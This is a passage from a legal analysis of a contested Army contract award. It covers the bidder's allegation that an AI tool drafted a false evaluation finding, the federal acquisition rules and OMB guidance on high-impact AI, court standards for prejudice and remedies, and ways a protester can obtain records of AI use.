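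The older part 15 therefore applied from the solicitation to the award. The department changed the other three parts after the bidders had submitted their proposals. Since changes to the regulation normally apply only to solicitations issued after they take effect, the older versions of those parts probably applied too.

The overhaul would not have changed the main duties much. According to the Nash & Cibinic Report's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul of Part 15* (2025), the selection official's responsibilities move from 15.303 to 15.201, and proposal evaluation moves from 15.305 to 15.202. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, lists the statutes on evaluation factors and awarding contracts among those the new text still implements.

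The rewrite could make a false finding harder to catch, though. Agencies used to negotiate with the bidders in a "competitive range" of all the most highly rated proposals. The range now contains the proposals that the contracting officer considers best suited for further negotiation. The officer also no longer has to negotiate with everyone in that range, according to George Mason University. A bidder whom the officer leaves out of negotiations has no chance to point out, before the award, that the board criticized something the bidder never proposed.

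### Whether a person must originate each finding

TRAX argued that courts defer to the judgments of officials and not to algorithms. Taken further, the argument would be that strengths and weaknesses are judgments only officials may make, so a person must come up with each one.

The rules offer some support for this. Under section 15.303, which the contracting site SamSearch reproduces, an agency head who replaces the contracting officer as selection official must appoint "another individual," so a program could not hold the post. The *Army Source Selection Supplement*, which applies to negotiated competitions worth more than $10 million, including White Sands, offers stronger support. It has each evaluator read the proposal independently and write down initial findings before the team meets. An evaluator who starts by editing a tool's list of weaknesses has arguably skipped that step.

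The opposing view is that officials don't have to write a finding themselves, as long as they review it before adopting it. Section 15.305 requires findings to rest on the announced criteria and appear in the file, but it doesn't specify who must write the first draft. Section 15.308 explicitly lets the selection official use other people's analyses. The Public Contracting Institute's *independent judgment of source selection authority* describes a 2022 protest in which the company Peraton claimed that the selection official had not exercised independent judgment. GAO denied the protest. The decision doesn't settle any question about AI, but it shows that a protester must do more than allege a lack of independent judgment.

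Adoption is also how evaluation boards already work. When a team reaches consensus, a strength that one member noticed becomes the whole team's finding. Requiring a person to originate each finding would have the odd effect of invalidating an accurate weakness that a tool suggested and an evaluator carefully confirmed, but not a careless one that the evaluator thought of alone. Adoption after review is the better reading of the federal regulation, although the Army's supplement makes this less clear for an Army board.

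Much then depends on what counts as review. Suppose three evaluators receive the same AI-drafted finding of a weakness in a proposal. The first has already read the whole proposal, checks the cited section and agrees. The second reads only the cited section. The third signs without opening the proposal. Section 15.305 defines evaluation as "an assessment of the proposal," and the third evaluator has assessed only the tool's draft. The second is a harder case, particularly if the proposal addressed the supposed weakness in another section.

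Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove that a human "meaningfully reviewed and stood behind" whatever AI produced. He expects a poorly documented review to look arbitrary, but Timm wrote in July 2026 that no bid protest had yet led to a decision on the merits of this issue.

The mirroring weakness is invalid on both views of who must originate findings, because it criticizes something TRAX did not propose and so does not assess TRAX's proposal. The dispute matters more for accurate findings, such as a strength that a tool identified in Southwest Range's proposal and the board accepted.

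### The budget office's memo on government AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget has issued more direct rules on AI, though not specifically for procurement. On April 3, 2025, its director, Russell Vought, told agencies to adopt AI faster and to take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses (Memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*).

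AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment "and other programs"
- their access to "critical government resources or services"
- human health and safety
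- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also give people affected by the tool's output a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies may adapt an existing appeals process, so a contracting office might cite bid protests as its process.

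Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. They must stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply. There are two exceptions:

- *Pilots.* A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people who interact with the tool opt out.
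- *Waivers.* The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular tool after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days.

The Army chose Southwest Range about two months before the April 2026 deadline, so even if its evaluation board used a high-impact tool, the Army still had time to document the practices. If the department certified them as pilots, the pilot exception might apply to some of the Army's newer projects, such as the two source selection tools ExecutiveGov reported it was planning. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a bidder could not sue just because an agency ignored it.

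### How the memo applies to the Defense Department

Timm writes that M-25-21 and a companion memo on buying AI apply to every agency except the Defense Department. For M-25-21, that is too broad. Its definition of an agency includes the military departments, and the Defense Department's exemptions are limited to particular requirements:

| Requirement in M-25-21 | Civilian agencies | Defense Department |
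|---|---|---|
| Minimum practices for high-impact AI | Applies | Applies, except to intelligence agencies |
| Public summaries of waivers | Applies | Applies, except to intelligence agencies |
| Public compliance plan | Applies | Applies |
| Public AI strategy | Applies to the largest agencies | Applies, but the strategy does not have to cover current and planned AI uses |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Applies | Exempt |

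The memo also does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. A tool that reads proposals on an ordinary unclassified office network probably would not count as part of one.

The exemption from the inventory comes from an act of Congress, the Advancing American AI Act, which the Department of Defense cited in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024). The department nevertheless promised to identify AI uses that could affect rights or safety and to make each one comply with the risk practices then in force. M-25-21 has since replaced M-24-10, so the promise shows the department's position in 2024 rather than what it does now.

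It is unclear how the department carries out the current memo. A table by the government technology vendor Carahsoft lists a January 2026 AI strategy for the department but no compliance plan. Carahsoft may have missed the plan, though a missing plan would not be unusual. FedScoop looked for the plans around the September 30, 2025 deadline and found neither a plan nor a strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies.

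No known document shows the Defense Department calling AI bid evaluations "high-impact." Washington Technology's article about the Army's $450 million award could suggest otherwise, but it used the term when reporting Timm's criticism of civilian agencies. Under the memo, a contract's size does not make an evaluation high-impact. The department does not have to publish an inventory, so the public cannot look up whether it uses AI to evaluate bids or how it classifies that use.

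### Whether bid evaluation is high-impact

Timm says there is "no doubt" that it is. He argues that a tool directly affects who gets a contract if it leads evaluators to disqualify a bidder, ranks proposals, or assigns strengths and weaknesses, and that this has significant effects on contractors and government spending.

But the memo's list of protected interests includes neither a contractor's sales nor government spending. The memo also has 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. These include decisions on loans, access to public housing and federal hiring, but none mentions procurement. The categories are not exhaustive, so an agency still has to apply the general definition of high-impact to bid evaluation.

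Timm's best argument from the text is probably that a contract is a critical government resource, or that competing for one counts as access to one of the "other programs." The definition covers organizations as well as people, so it could protect a company like TRAX. But a bidder wants to sell something to the government, while people seek education, housing and credit for themselves. The memo's history also favors a narrower reading. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the memo to a decade of advocacy that led to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Losing bidders were presumably not a major concern in that advocacy.

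The tool's output must also be a principal basis for the decision. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the label just by having an official sign the award. But AI can be part of a decision without being a principal basis for it. A tool that only checks for missing pages would normally have little influence, unless an official rejected a bid because of its report.

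If a tool wrote the mirroring weakness that TRAX challenged, its output would be hard to call a principal basis for the award, because GAO concluded that the selection official had not relied on that weakness. If a tool had instead identified several of Southwest Range's significant strengths, which TRAX also challenged, and the board had accepted them without much thought, its output could well have been a principal basis. An agency usually has to classify a tool before it knows which findings will decide a competition, which is a reason to be cautious with any tool that drafts findings.

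The case against the label is somewhat stronger on the text alone, because a contract award does not fit easily among the protected interests. Timm's practical argument is better than his textual one, because testing the tool, training its users and monitoring its mistakes would be sensible for AI that drafts findings in a $450 million competition, however the agency classifies it.

### What civilian agencies report

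Timm reviewed the AI inventories that civilian agencies published in 2026 and found more than 50 uses of generative AI, AI agents or language processing in procurement or administrative work. Agencies had labeled only one of them high-impact, a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) system for claims and financial decisions. Some of the others probably have little to do with choosing contractors, so his count does not show that agencies mislabeled 50 bid evaluation tools.

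At least one entry is much closer to what TRAX alleged. The Department of Health and Human Services listed AI that assists reviews and helps write technical evaluation documents, and did not classify it as high-impact. If those documents contain the strengths and weaknesses that an award is based on, the department should be able to explain why the tool's output is not a principal basis for the award. There may be a good explanation, for example that evaluators reach their findings first and use the tool only to improve the wording.

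Timm also criticizes the VA, which advertises AI for compliance checks and for drafting and analyzing procurement documents. He writes that because the VA did not label this use high-impact, it had no independent review, ongoing monitoring or operator training. In June 2026, the VA's inspector general found that officials had wrongly compared AI chat tools to a search engine when they decided that one called VA GPT was not high-impact. But that report was about clinical use, where a wrong answer about a patient clearly affects health and safety, which are on the memo's list. The finding doesn't establish that VA GPT is also high-impact when contracting staff use it.

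The lack of labels still hurts bidders. A civilian agency that treats a tool as high-impact must produce an assessment and monitor the tool's performance. Without the label, it may never measure how often the tool misreads a proposal. M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to tell bidders in the solicitation when a use of AI in bid evaluation is high-impact, though Timm argues that they must. M-25-22, the companion memo, mainly covers AI that the government buys.

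### Rules proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the FAR Council began turning the overhaul into permanent regulations. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, the first proposals covered 20 parts, including those on inherently governmental functions, service contracts and protests. Part 15 was not among them. None of the changes Schwabe highlights would limit AI in bid evaluation.

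One proposed change could help a bidder that suspects a false finding. If the bidder protests to the agency and asks for a review above the contracting officer, the agency would be allowed, but not required, to give it a redacted copy of the final technical evaluation of its own proposal, along with the selection decision. The bidder could then check each weakness against what it wrote and add new complaints. The agency would aim to decide the protest within 35 days. However, the final evaluation might not show what an AI tool had contributed to earlier drafts.

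In the same proposal, a new statement of purpose for the protest system calls for "clear and substantiated allegations" and discourages companies from protesting just to get an explanation of the award. A company that suspects a finding came from AI but cannot see the agency's records may have trouble meeting that standard.

Under another proposed rule, every section of the regulation that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the FAR Council renewed it. The requirement that a selection official use independent judgment could expire this way if it has no basis in statute. The duty to judge proposals on the announced factors is safer because a federal statute requires it.

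In June 2026 the GSA released a second version of a clause that would require contractors to disclose the generative AI they use to perform government contracts. Timm points out that the GSA would not have to disclose its own use of such tools.

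## What TRAX must prove in court

To get a court to overturn an award, the losing bidder has to show that the agency's decision was unlawful and that, without the error, it would have had a substantial chance of winning. Showing that the agency broke one of these rules is not enough by itself. TRAX settled before a judge ruled on either point, but any company that blames AI for a bad evaluation will have to prove both.

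### The two steps

The Court of Federal Claims hears bid protests under 28 U.S.C. 1491(b) and applies the standards of 5 U.S.C. 706, part of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 706, a court sets aside an agency decision that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law." The court must also take account of "the rule of prejudicial error," so it does not overturn a decision because of a harmless mistake.

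A bidder needs standing before a judge will consider either step, and TRAX's earlier lawsuit over White Sands failed because TRAX lacked it. Standing was unlikely to be an obstacle in 2026, because TRAX had earned top ratings and offered a lower price than the winner.

The leading case on the two steps is *Bannum, Inc. v. United States* (2005), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims. Bannum had held a Bureau of Prisons contract for community correction services in South Carolina and lost the next one to a rival. The bureau scored bids out of 1,500 points, including 400 for past performance. Bannum received 296 points for past performance and lost by 74.5 points overall. The bureau had broken the rules because nobody with authority over the contracting officer had reviewed the performance reports that Bannum disputed.

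When a contracting officer rescored Bannum's past performance, Bannum gained only 16 points, and nothing in the record suggested that a proper review would add another 60. Such a review could in theory have restored up to 104 points, enough to win the contract, but the court said Bannum's argument rested on "mere numerical possibility, not evidence."

Bannum had to prove only that it had a "substantial chance" of winning, not that it would have won. The court did not give a percentage. A hypothetical bidder with a 30% chance of winning a corrected competition would probably still lose, but a judge might call its chance substantial. In a dispute over Air Force construction work, a judge ordered a new price analysis after finding "a greater than an insubstantial chance" that the protester could win a contract, according to Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract*.

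The appeals court also held that the trial judge decides prejudice as a question of fact, based on the record and without deferring to the agency. At White Sands, the Army called its mistake harmless and GAO agreed, but a judge could have disagreed with both. An appeals court would have overturned the judge's finding only for clear error.

Sixteen years later, another losing bidder tried to skip the second step in the Federal Circuit case *System Studies & Simulation, Inc. v. United States* (2021), which concerned an Army contract for helicopter flight training. The Army had credited the winner, CAE, with a strength for a "significant cost savings benefit." The trial judge found this irrational because any savings would be small and unpredictable. The judge still let the award stand because CAE was well ahead in that part of the evaluation for other reasons, and the selection official had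 not lowered CAE's price to reflect the supposed savings.

System Studies argued that courts should presume harm whenever an agency acts irrationally. The appeals court disagreed, with one of the three judges dissenting. The protester always has to show harm, even when it is obvious.

Going to court did not give TRAX an easier test of prejudice, because GAO, like the court, asks whether the protester had a substantial chance of winning, and it resolves doubts in the protester's favor. In its complaint, as quoted by Defense One, TRAX argues there was "a reasonable possibility" that removing the weakness "could have changed the award decision." That wording is close to GAO's own language on prejudice, but it may fall short of a substantial chance of winning, since many things that could change a decision probably wouldn't.

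### Which findings were unlawful

TRAX had little left to prove about the mirroring weakness at the first step. The Army had conceded the mistake, and an agency has no rational basis for criticizing something a bidder did not propose.

GAO sustained a protest over a similar error in 2026. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* describes a Defense Intelligence Agency competition in which bidders gave oral presentations. The agency recorded one negative finding against a bidder, SOSi, because evaluators believed it had referred to an outdated network once used in Afghanistan. The recording of SOSi's presentation contained no such reference, and the agency's only support for the finding was the evaluators' own conclusion. SmallGovCon's account does not mention AI, so the evaluators may well have made this error without it.

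Southwest Range's strengths, which GAO had upheld, were harder to challenge. A judge would have reviewed them afresh, but under a test that favors the agency. The Federal Circuit has noted that courts ask whether the agency gave "a coherent and reasonable explanation of its exercise of discretion," and that a protester who says it did not bears a "heavy burden."

The Army failed that test in January 2026. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes the case, *Eleit Technology v. United States*, a dispute over an order from the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The evaluators had rated both Eleit and the winner, LogiCore, "Acceptable." In their worksheets, they largely repeated the solicitation's definition of that rating and wrote that the proposals "meet requirements," without identifying anything in either proposal that justified the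 rating.

The judge found two more problems. The Army had promised to choose the offer with the "greatest overall benefit," but the evaluators checked only whether each proposal was good enough and identified no differences between them, so the selection official had no basis for a tradeoff. The Army had also said that any experience a bidder relied on must be less than five years old. LogiCore cited much older work, and the evaluators did not record whether they had counted it. The judge blocked the $10.9 million order. *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract* (Setty, 2026) reported that the judge saw a "substantial chance" that Eleit would have won after a proper evaluation.

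*Eleit* would have helped TRAX less than it might seem. The White Sands evaluation board did distinguish between the proposals and gave reasons for its findings. TRAX complained that the Army's records did not show who, or what, came up with those reasons. The judge in *Eleit* required a rational connection between a proposal and its rating, and a finding can meet that requirement regardless of who or what drafted it.

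A board that uses AI might find it easier to satisfy *Eleit*. The Army's evaluators had failed to give specific reasons for their ratings, but a language model can write a specific, plausible one for every rating in seconds. A judge would have to compare those reasons with the proposals to discover that one was false.

### Whether it matters that AI wrote a finding

One view is that it doesn't legally matter whether AI wrote a finding. Section 706 concerns what the agency did, so an unsupported finding is unlawful and a well-supported one is sound, whether a person or a program wrote it. Judges who take this view only have to read the finding and the proposal, not investigate the agency's software.

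GAO has treated at least one bidder's suspected AI error like any other factual error. In a June 2025 protest, Oready cited pages that did not exist. Burr & Forman considers this very likely a hallucination, because the company had misused AI in numerous other protests, but GAO did not attribute the error to AI. The Court of Federal Claims took a similar approach to legal filings in 2025, when it wrote that "use of AI, by itself, does not violate this Court's Rules," but that citing fake cases does.

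GAO was less forgiving when companies cited made-up legal authorities. In September 2025 it dismissed four of Oready's protests at once as a sanction for repeatedly giving it false material. The sanction would have been about as deserved if a person had made up the citations by hand.

These examples don't settle the question for agencies, because judges defer to an agency's evaluation but not to a protester's filings. They defer because contracting officials are "entitled to exercise discretion upon a broad range of issues," a phrase the Federal Circuit quoted from earlier cases. The opposing view is that if no official exercised discretion over a finding, there is no judgment to defer to. TRAX made this argument when it wrote that the court defers to agency judgments, "not algorithms."

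The two views lead to the same result for the mirroring weakness and for facts that a judge can look up in a proposal. They differ over findings that are reasonable but that no official really made, such as a significant strength that a tool suggested and the evaluators accepted without thinking. A judge who considered AI origin irrelevant would ask whether a sensible evaluator could have reached that conclusion, and would probably leave the finding alone. A judge who took TRAX's view would have to send the finding back to the board, since judges don't rate proposals themselves.

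The first view is better for most findings, because it lets a judge correct errors without throwing out accurate work. TRAX's argument is persuasive for the narrow group of unreviewed findings that depend on judgment. But TRAX would also have had to show that the selection official's own comparison merely repeated a tool's labels.

Whether AI wrote a finding could also matter as evidence. If the Army had admitted that a tool wrote the mirroring weakness, the judge would have had good reason to read the tool's other findings more skeptically, which is different from treating them as unlawful because a tool wrote them. Lawyers who spoke to Federal News Network thought TRAX might struggle to prove that the evaluation was arbitrary and capricious.

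### How many findings would have to fall

TRAX's chance of winning would have depended on which findings the judge struck out. The table starts with the finding the Army conceded and then removes some of the strengths that TRAX challenged. The last column divides Southwest Range's $29.4 million price premium by its lead in significant strengths. The Army did not price strengths this way, and an official is not supposed to decide by counting them, but the figure shows roughly how much each remaining advantage would have to be worth to justify the premium.

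| What the judge removes | Southwest Range | TRAX | Premium per extra significant strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mirroring weakness | 5 significant strengths, 4 strengths | 1 significant strength, 4 strengths | $7.3 million |
| The weakness and the significant strength for staff retention | 4 significant strengths, 4 strengths | 1 significant strength, 4 strengths | $9.8 million |
| The weakness and all three significant strengths that GAO discussed | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths | 1 significant strength, 4 strengths | $29.4 million |

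**Only the weakness.** TRAX argued that the Army paid $29.4 million more because it saw a gap in quality between the two proposals, and that the false weakness made that gap look wider. The selection official also listed the weakness when he compared the proposals, so he knew of it when he decided that they differed meaningfully.

GAO replied that the official had not relied on the weakness, because he justified his choice entirely by Southwest Range's strengths. A judge would probably have agreed. In *System Studies*, the courts likewise examined how the selection official had used the false finding and concluded that it had not affected the comparison. TRAX could not prove that the weakness mattered from the price premium alone, since the premium was the same before and after the correction. It also needed evidence that the official would have seen a noticeably smaller gap between the proposals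 without the weakness.

The SOSi case shows what such evidence might look like. The Defense Intelligence Agency picked the winner partly because it believed SOSi, unlike the winner, had relied on an outdated network. Without that finding, both companies would have had a "high confidence" rating and no negative findings, and GAO could not tell which the agency would have preferred. Removing the weakness at White Sands might have made TRAX's color ratings match Southwest Range's, but Southwest Range would still have had four more significant strengths.

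The size of the premium was not suspicious in itself either. Four months earlier, GAO had let the Army pay TRAX a slightly larger percentage premium over Southwest Range's price for the test center contract.

TRAX might have done better to argue that the official had not properly explained why the premium was worth paying. PubK's *Best Value Tradeoff Requires More than Boilerplate Pablum* describes a case brought by AccelGov and another company in which the Court of Federal Claims found such an explanation too glib, because an agency cannot just say that the more expensive proposal is better. The White Sands official did more than that, but a judge might still have asked what benefits the Army expected from those strengths and why they were worth $29.4 million.

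An error that also undermined one significant strength would affect something the official relied on. In *System Studies*, the trial judge indicated that losing a strength based on quality, rather than on supposed savings, might have required a new analysis. Southwest Range received only two significant strengths for management and staffing, the most important part of the evaluation, and one of them was for staff retention. If the judge in TRAX's case had found that strength unreasonable, TRAX would have had a serious argument that the Army should weigh the proposals again.

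TRAX could still have lost. Pillsbury summarizes a 2025 case over a $128 million Energy Department contract to run the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The department had judged part of National Energy Security Operations' proposal on unannounced criteria, but the court upheld the award because the winner was too far ahead on management approach, the most important factor. Southwest Range, with four significant strengths to TRAX's one, might also have been too far ahead.

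If all three significant strengths that GAO discussed were removed, the totals would be almost level, and the change would be greater still under management and staffing, the most important subfactor. Two of the three were Southwest Range's only significant strengths under that subfactor. Without them, it would have had four ordinary strengths there, against one significant strength and two ordinary ones for TRAX. Southwest Range's lead in significant strengths would come entirely from continuity of operations, which counted for much less.

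TRAX would very likely have had a substantial chance of winning with those findings and a price $29.4 million lower. But it would first have had to persuade the judge that three findings were unreasonable, which would have been difficult because GAO had found text supporting each one. TRAX could easily prove a different error, but that error probably made no difference to the award.

**The origin of every finding is unknown.** This is closest to what the public knows about White Sands, even after the Army's apology.

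If it is legally irrelevant whether a finding came from AI, the judge doesn't need to know. The judge checks the challenged findings against the proposals and removes any that fail, which leads to one of the cases above. If courts defer only to officials' judgments, the whole evaluation is in doubt, because the selection official's comparison would rest on findings that may not be anyone's judgment. The judge would then have a reason to send everything back to the Army.

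The second result is less likely because the protester has to prove both the error and the harm. A gap in the records about who wrote a finding would therefore ordinarily hurt TRAX more than the Army. TRAX could have tried to overcome this by comparing the gap to the one in *Eleit*, where the judge could not review the evaluation at all because the Army had not explained it. But the White Sands board had given reasons, and a judge could test those without knowing who wrote them. A judge would probably have required TRAX to identify at least one more bad finding.

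If an AI tool drafted the findings on both proposals, it could also have harmed TRAX by missing a feature of TRAX's proposal that deserved credit. Correcting that mistake would improve TRAX's evaluation and narrow the gap between the two proposals. But TRAX would have had to identify the feature and explain why it was unreasonable for the Army to ignore it. Otherwise it would be in the same position as Bannum, which knew how many points it needed but could not show where they would come from.

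### What the court can order

Proving both steps does not guarantee a remedy, as Noblis MSD learned in March 2026. Like TRAX, Noblis lost at GAO and then went to court. It was challenging the Navy's award to Solute of a contract for engineering and networking services worth about $100 million. In *Noblis MSD, LLC v. United States* (2026), Chief Judge Solomson of the Court of Federal Claims found that the Navy had made a prejudicial error in evaluating Solute's proposal. *Bid Protesters Beware* (Perry, 2026) identifies the error as an improper evaluation of past performance.

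Noblis still did not get an injunction. When deciding whether to grant one, judges consider whether the protester has won on the merits, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without an order, how that harm compares with the harm to others, and what serves the public interest. Noblis had not argued these points properly, so Solomson called its victory "pyrrhic" and let the contract continue. Pillsbury's *Procedure Over Substance* says that proving a real, prejudicial error would typically put a protester in a strong position. Eleit had proved such an error two months earlier and got its injunction.

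Noblis got a decision about five and a half months after filing its complaint. If TRAX's case had taken as long, the judge would have ruled around mid-January 2027. Southwest Range would have worked under the new contract until then unless the judge paused the contract.

Even a good case that the evaluation was flawed may not be enough for a preliminary injunction. Bloomberg Law's *ASRC Fails to Block $76 Million Homeland Security Support Award* (2026) reports that a judge thought ASRC was likely to prove flaws in the government's evaluation but refused to halt the winner's contracts, because the court could fully remedy ASRC's complaints in its final decision. At White Sands, the judge would also have had to consider national defense, as section 1491(b) requires. A pause might not have helped TRAX much, because the Army could have asked Southwest Range, the previous contractor, to keep working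 under a temporary extension.

TRAX asked for a new evaluation and a new award decision. The result can depend on whether such an order allows new proposals. In May 2025, a judge ordered the Army to reconsider the original offers for logistics work at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, but the Army changed its solicitation and invited revised proposals. Bloomberg Law's *Gemini Shows Army Deviated From Court Order in Logistics Protest* (2026) reports that the judge found this contrary to the "remedial spirit" of the order and told the Army to choose from the original offers. A similar order at White Sands would have preserved TRAX's price advantage. If the Army could have invited new proposals, Southwest Range might have cut its price or clarified its promise to keep the whole workforce.

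The company that sued can also lose again in a new evaluation, either to the same winner or to another competitor. Before the lawsuit over CAE's cost savings, System Studies persuaded a judge to throw out an earlier award of the same helicopter training contract to L3 Doss Aviation. The Army evaluated the bids again and chose CAE.

A judge takes a greater risk by deciding which company can have the contract. In 2024, the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers had wrongly rejected Anders Construction's bid for diving services in Louisiana, and barred the Corps from proceeding with any other company. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Prevails in Challenge to Order Directing Army Corps Contract* (2026), the Federal Circuit reversed the ruling in May 2026 because the Corps had correctly found the bid technically unacceptable. TRAX asked for less, since its request left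 the choice of contractor to the Army.

Section 1491(b) limits monetary relief to the cost of preparing a bid, so a company that should have won a $450 million contract cannot recover its lost profit. It may not recover its bid costs either. Mayvin, a Virginia contractor, asked for those costs after the court ruled against the Army's cancellation of a $365 million engineering procurement. Bloomberg Law's *Mayvin Denied Proposal Costs Despite Army's Flawed Cancellation* (2026) reports that the judge refused because Mayvin had not shown that the Army's errors caused it to spend the money. TRAX could have faced the same problem, because it had already written its proposal when the board recorded the false weakness.

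## How AI's part in an evaluation can be proved

A company that suspects AI misread its proposal needs the agency's prompts, drafts and logs to prove it. But courts presume that officials did their work properly, so the company may need some evidence before it can get those records. TRAX had little more than the conceded error and the Army's failure to explain it.

A protester can sometimes avoid this problem by proving only that a finding is false. SOSi did so in GAO's *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026), the case in which a recording contradicted the evaluators' criticism. AI's role matters more for findings a protester can't disprove, such as a rival's strengths.

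### Questions at the debriefing

The debriefing is usually a losing bidder's first chance to ask about AI. Burr & Forman suggests asking the agency pointed questions about how far it used generative AI to evaluate proposals.

The company should ask about everyone involved in the evaluation, so that the answer doesn't cover only the selection official, as the Army's answer to TRAX did. It could ask: "Did any evaluator, adviser or support contractor use AI to summarize, check or assess our proposal, and for which findings?" The company should also ask which page supports each weakness. An official can answer that without knowing about software, and a wrong page number is useful to the company whether a person or a tool chose it.

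The agency may decline to answer, but that doesn't show that it used AI. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, told Federal News Network that contractors will probably start pressing agencies about their plans for AI, and that agencies will tell them "a little bit, but not a lot." He would like agencies to state in solicitations whether and where they will use AI, and to explain how people validated its recommendations. A bidder with that information would still have to prove what the AI did, but not that the agency used it.

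### The agency report and the Salient case

When a company protests at GAO, the agency responds with a report that includes the contracting officer's statement, a legal memorandum and evaluation documents. The company then files comments on the report. If the comments don't address the agency's response to an argument, the company can lose that argument.

That happened to Salient CRGT. According to GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, wanted cloud services for the system the government uses to vet its personnel. It received 11 bids and chose Omni Fed in June 2025. Salient protested, so the agency reevaluated both companies and chose Omni again. Omni was rated "high confidence" on all three factors that received confidence ratings, and its price was about $472 million. Salient was rated "low confidence" on two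 of those factors, and its price was about $550 million.

Salient alleged that the agency had improperly relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. It raised this as part of its complaints about the ratings, not as a separate ground of protest. The agency attested in its report that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids, and Salient did not respond to this in its comments. GAO therefore treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in a footnote on January 5, 2026, without deciding whether anyone had used AI. Burr & Forman thinks Salient dropped the allegation because it lacked the information to support it.

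Salient could have replied that the agency's statement did not rule out AI, because human evaluators can assess a bid using a list of weaknesses drafted by AI. That reply would have preserved the argument, although GAO might still have accepted the agency's word.

Even proof of AI use probably wouldn't have won Salient the order. GAO reasoned that if both low ratings became high ones, Salient would only have matched Omni's ratings, at a price about $78 million higher. The Army had already turned down another bidder that matched Omni's ratings at a higher price.

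Press accounts of the case differ slightly. Defense One (2026) reported that GAO dismissed the allegation, which could suggest that GAO had investigated it. Washington Technology added that GAO considered it abandoned, which matches the decision. Both described the buyer only as a Defense Department subagency. This protest is also easily confused with another that Salient lost. *GovCIO loses GAO IT services recompete to SAIC*, in Washington Technology, covers that case, in which GAO itself was buying the IT services. GAO unsealed that decision on the same day in January.

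TRAX, which made the best-known later allegation, received a settlement and an apology. It had two advantages over Salient. The Army had admitted that a finding was false, while Salient had no admitted error to cite. The Army's denial also covered only the selection official, while the agency's statement in Salient's case covered the evaluators. Neither company obtained a ruling on what an AI tool had written.

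### The administrative record in court

In court, the government has to compile the administrative record, which can include documents from an earlier GAO protest. This was an issue in *Bannum, Inc* (2009), a Court of Federal Claims lawsuit by a company that had lost a prisons contract. A judge in TRAX's case would therefore probably have seen anything the Army told GAO about AI.

The Federal Circuit's decision in *Oak Grove Technologies, LLC v. US* (2024) is the best guide to what else belongs in the record. The court endorsed a description of the record as the information the agency relied on, plus any documents that show how it made its decision. Oak Grove had lost the bidding for an Army contract, worth up to $245 million, to train special forces. It alleged that the chair of the evaluation board had steered the contract to the winner.

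The government left out of the record a letter removing the chair and a report that questioned another bidder's finances. It produced them only after the lawyers had finished their briefs and oral arguments. The trial judge ordered the government to pay the legal costs this had caused Oak Grove. The appeals court upheld that order, even though it threw out Oak Grove's victory on the contract itself.

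The ruling on the letter would help a company that suspects AI was used in its evaluation. The government contended that the letter gave reasons unrelated to Oak Grove's allegations. The court held that the letter belonged in the record anyway, because the government knew when it compiled the record that Oak Grove was accusing the chair of misconduct. A company that alleges in its complaint that an AI tool drafted a particular weakness puts the government on notice in the same way. A general suspicion that AI was used would help less, because the government couldn't tell from it which records matter.

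If documents seem to be missing, the company can ask the judge to complete the record or to supplement it. Completing the record means adding material that the agency had and should have included. Supplementing it means adding evidence from outside the agency's decision, such as an expert's report written for the lawsuit.

The test for supplementing the record comes from the Federal Circuit's *Axiom Resource Management, Inc. v. United States* (2009). Axiom was challenging a military health care contract, and the trial judge let it add declarations from its employees and hired consultants. The judge's practice was to let both sides add whatever they wanted. The appeals court reversed, holding that a judge must first ask whether the existing record allows meaningful review and may add outside evidence only if it doesn't.

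Completing the record should be easier than supplementing it. The Court of Federal Claims' *Joint Venture of Comint Systems Corporation and EyeIT.com, Inc. v. United States* (2011) distinguishes the two kinds of request. The court has also called reliance on *Axiom* against a request to complete the record "misplaced", though it acknowledged that another of its decisions pointed the other way.

Under these tests, the records that AI leaves behind are not equally easy to get:

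| Record | Argument for including it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Output that an evaluator used | The agency relied on it | The agency may not have saved it |
| Prompts | They reveal how the agency arrived at the finding | The government may argue that they expose an official's private reasoning |
| Logs of who used the tool and when | They can confirm or contradict the agency's account | No evaluator relied on them to judge a proposal |
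| Edited drafts | They show what a person changed | The government may claim that drafts are privileged |

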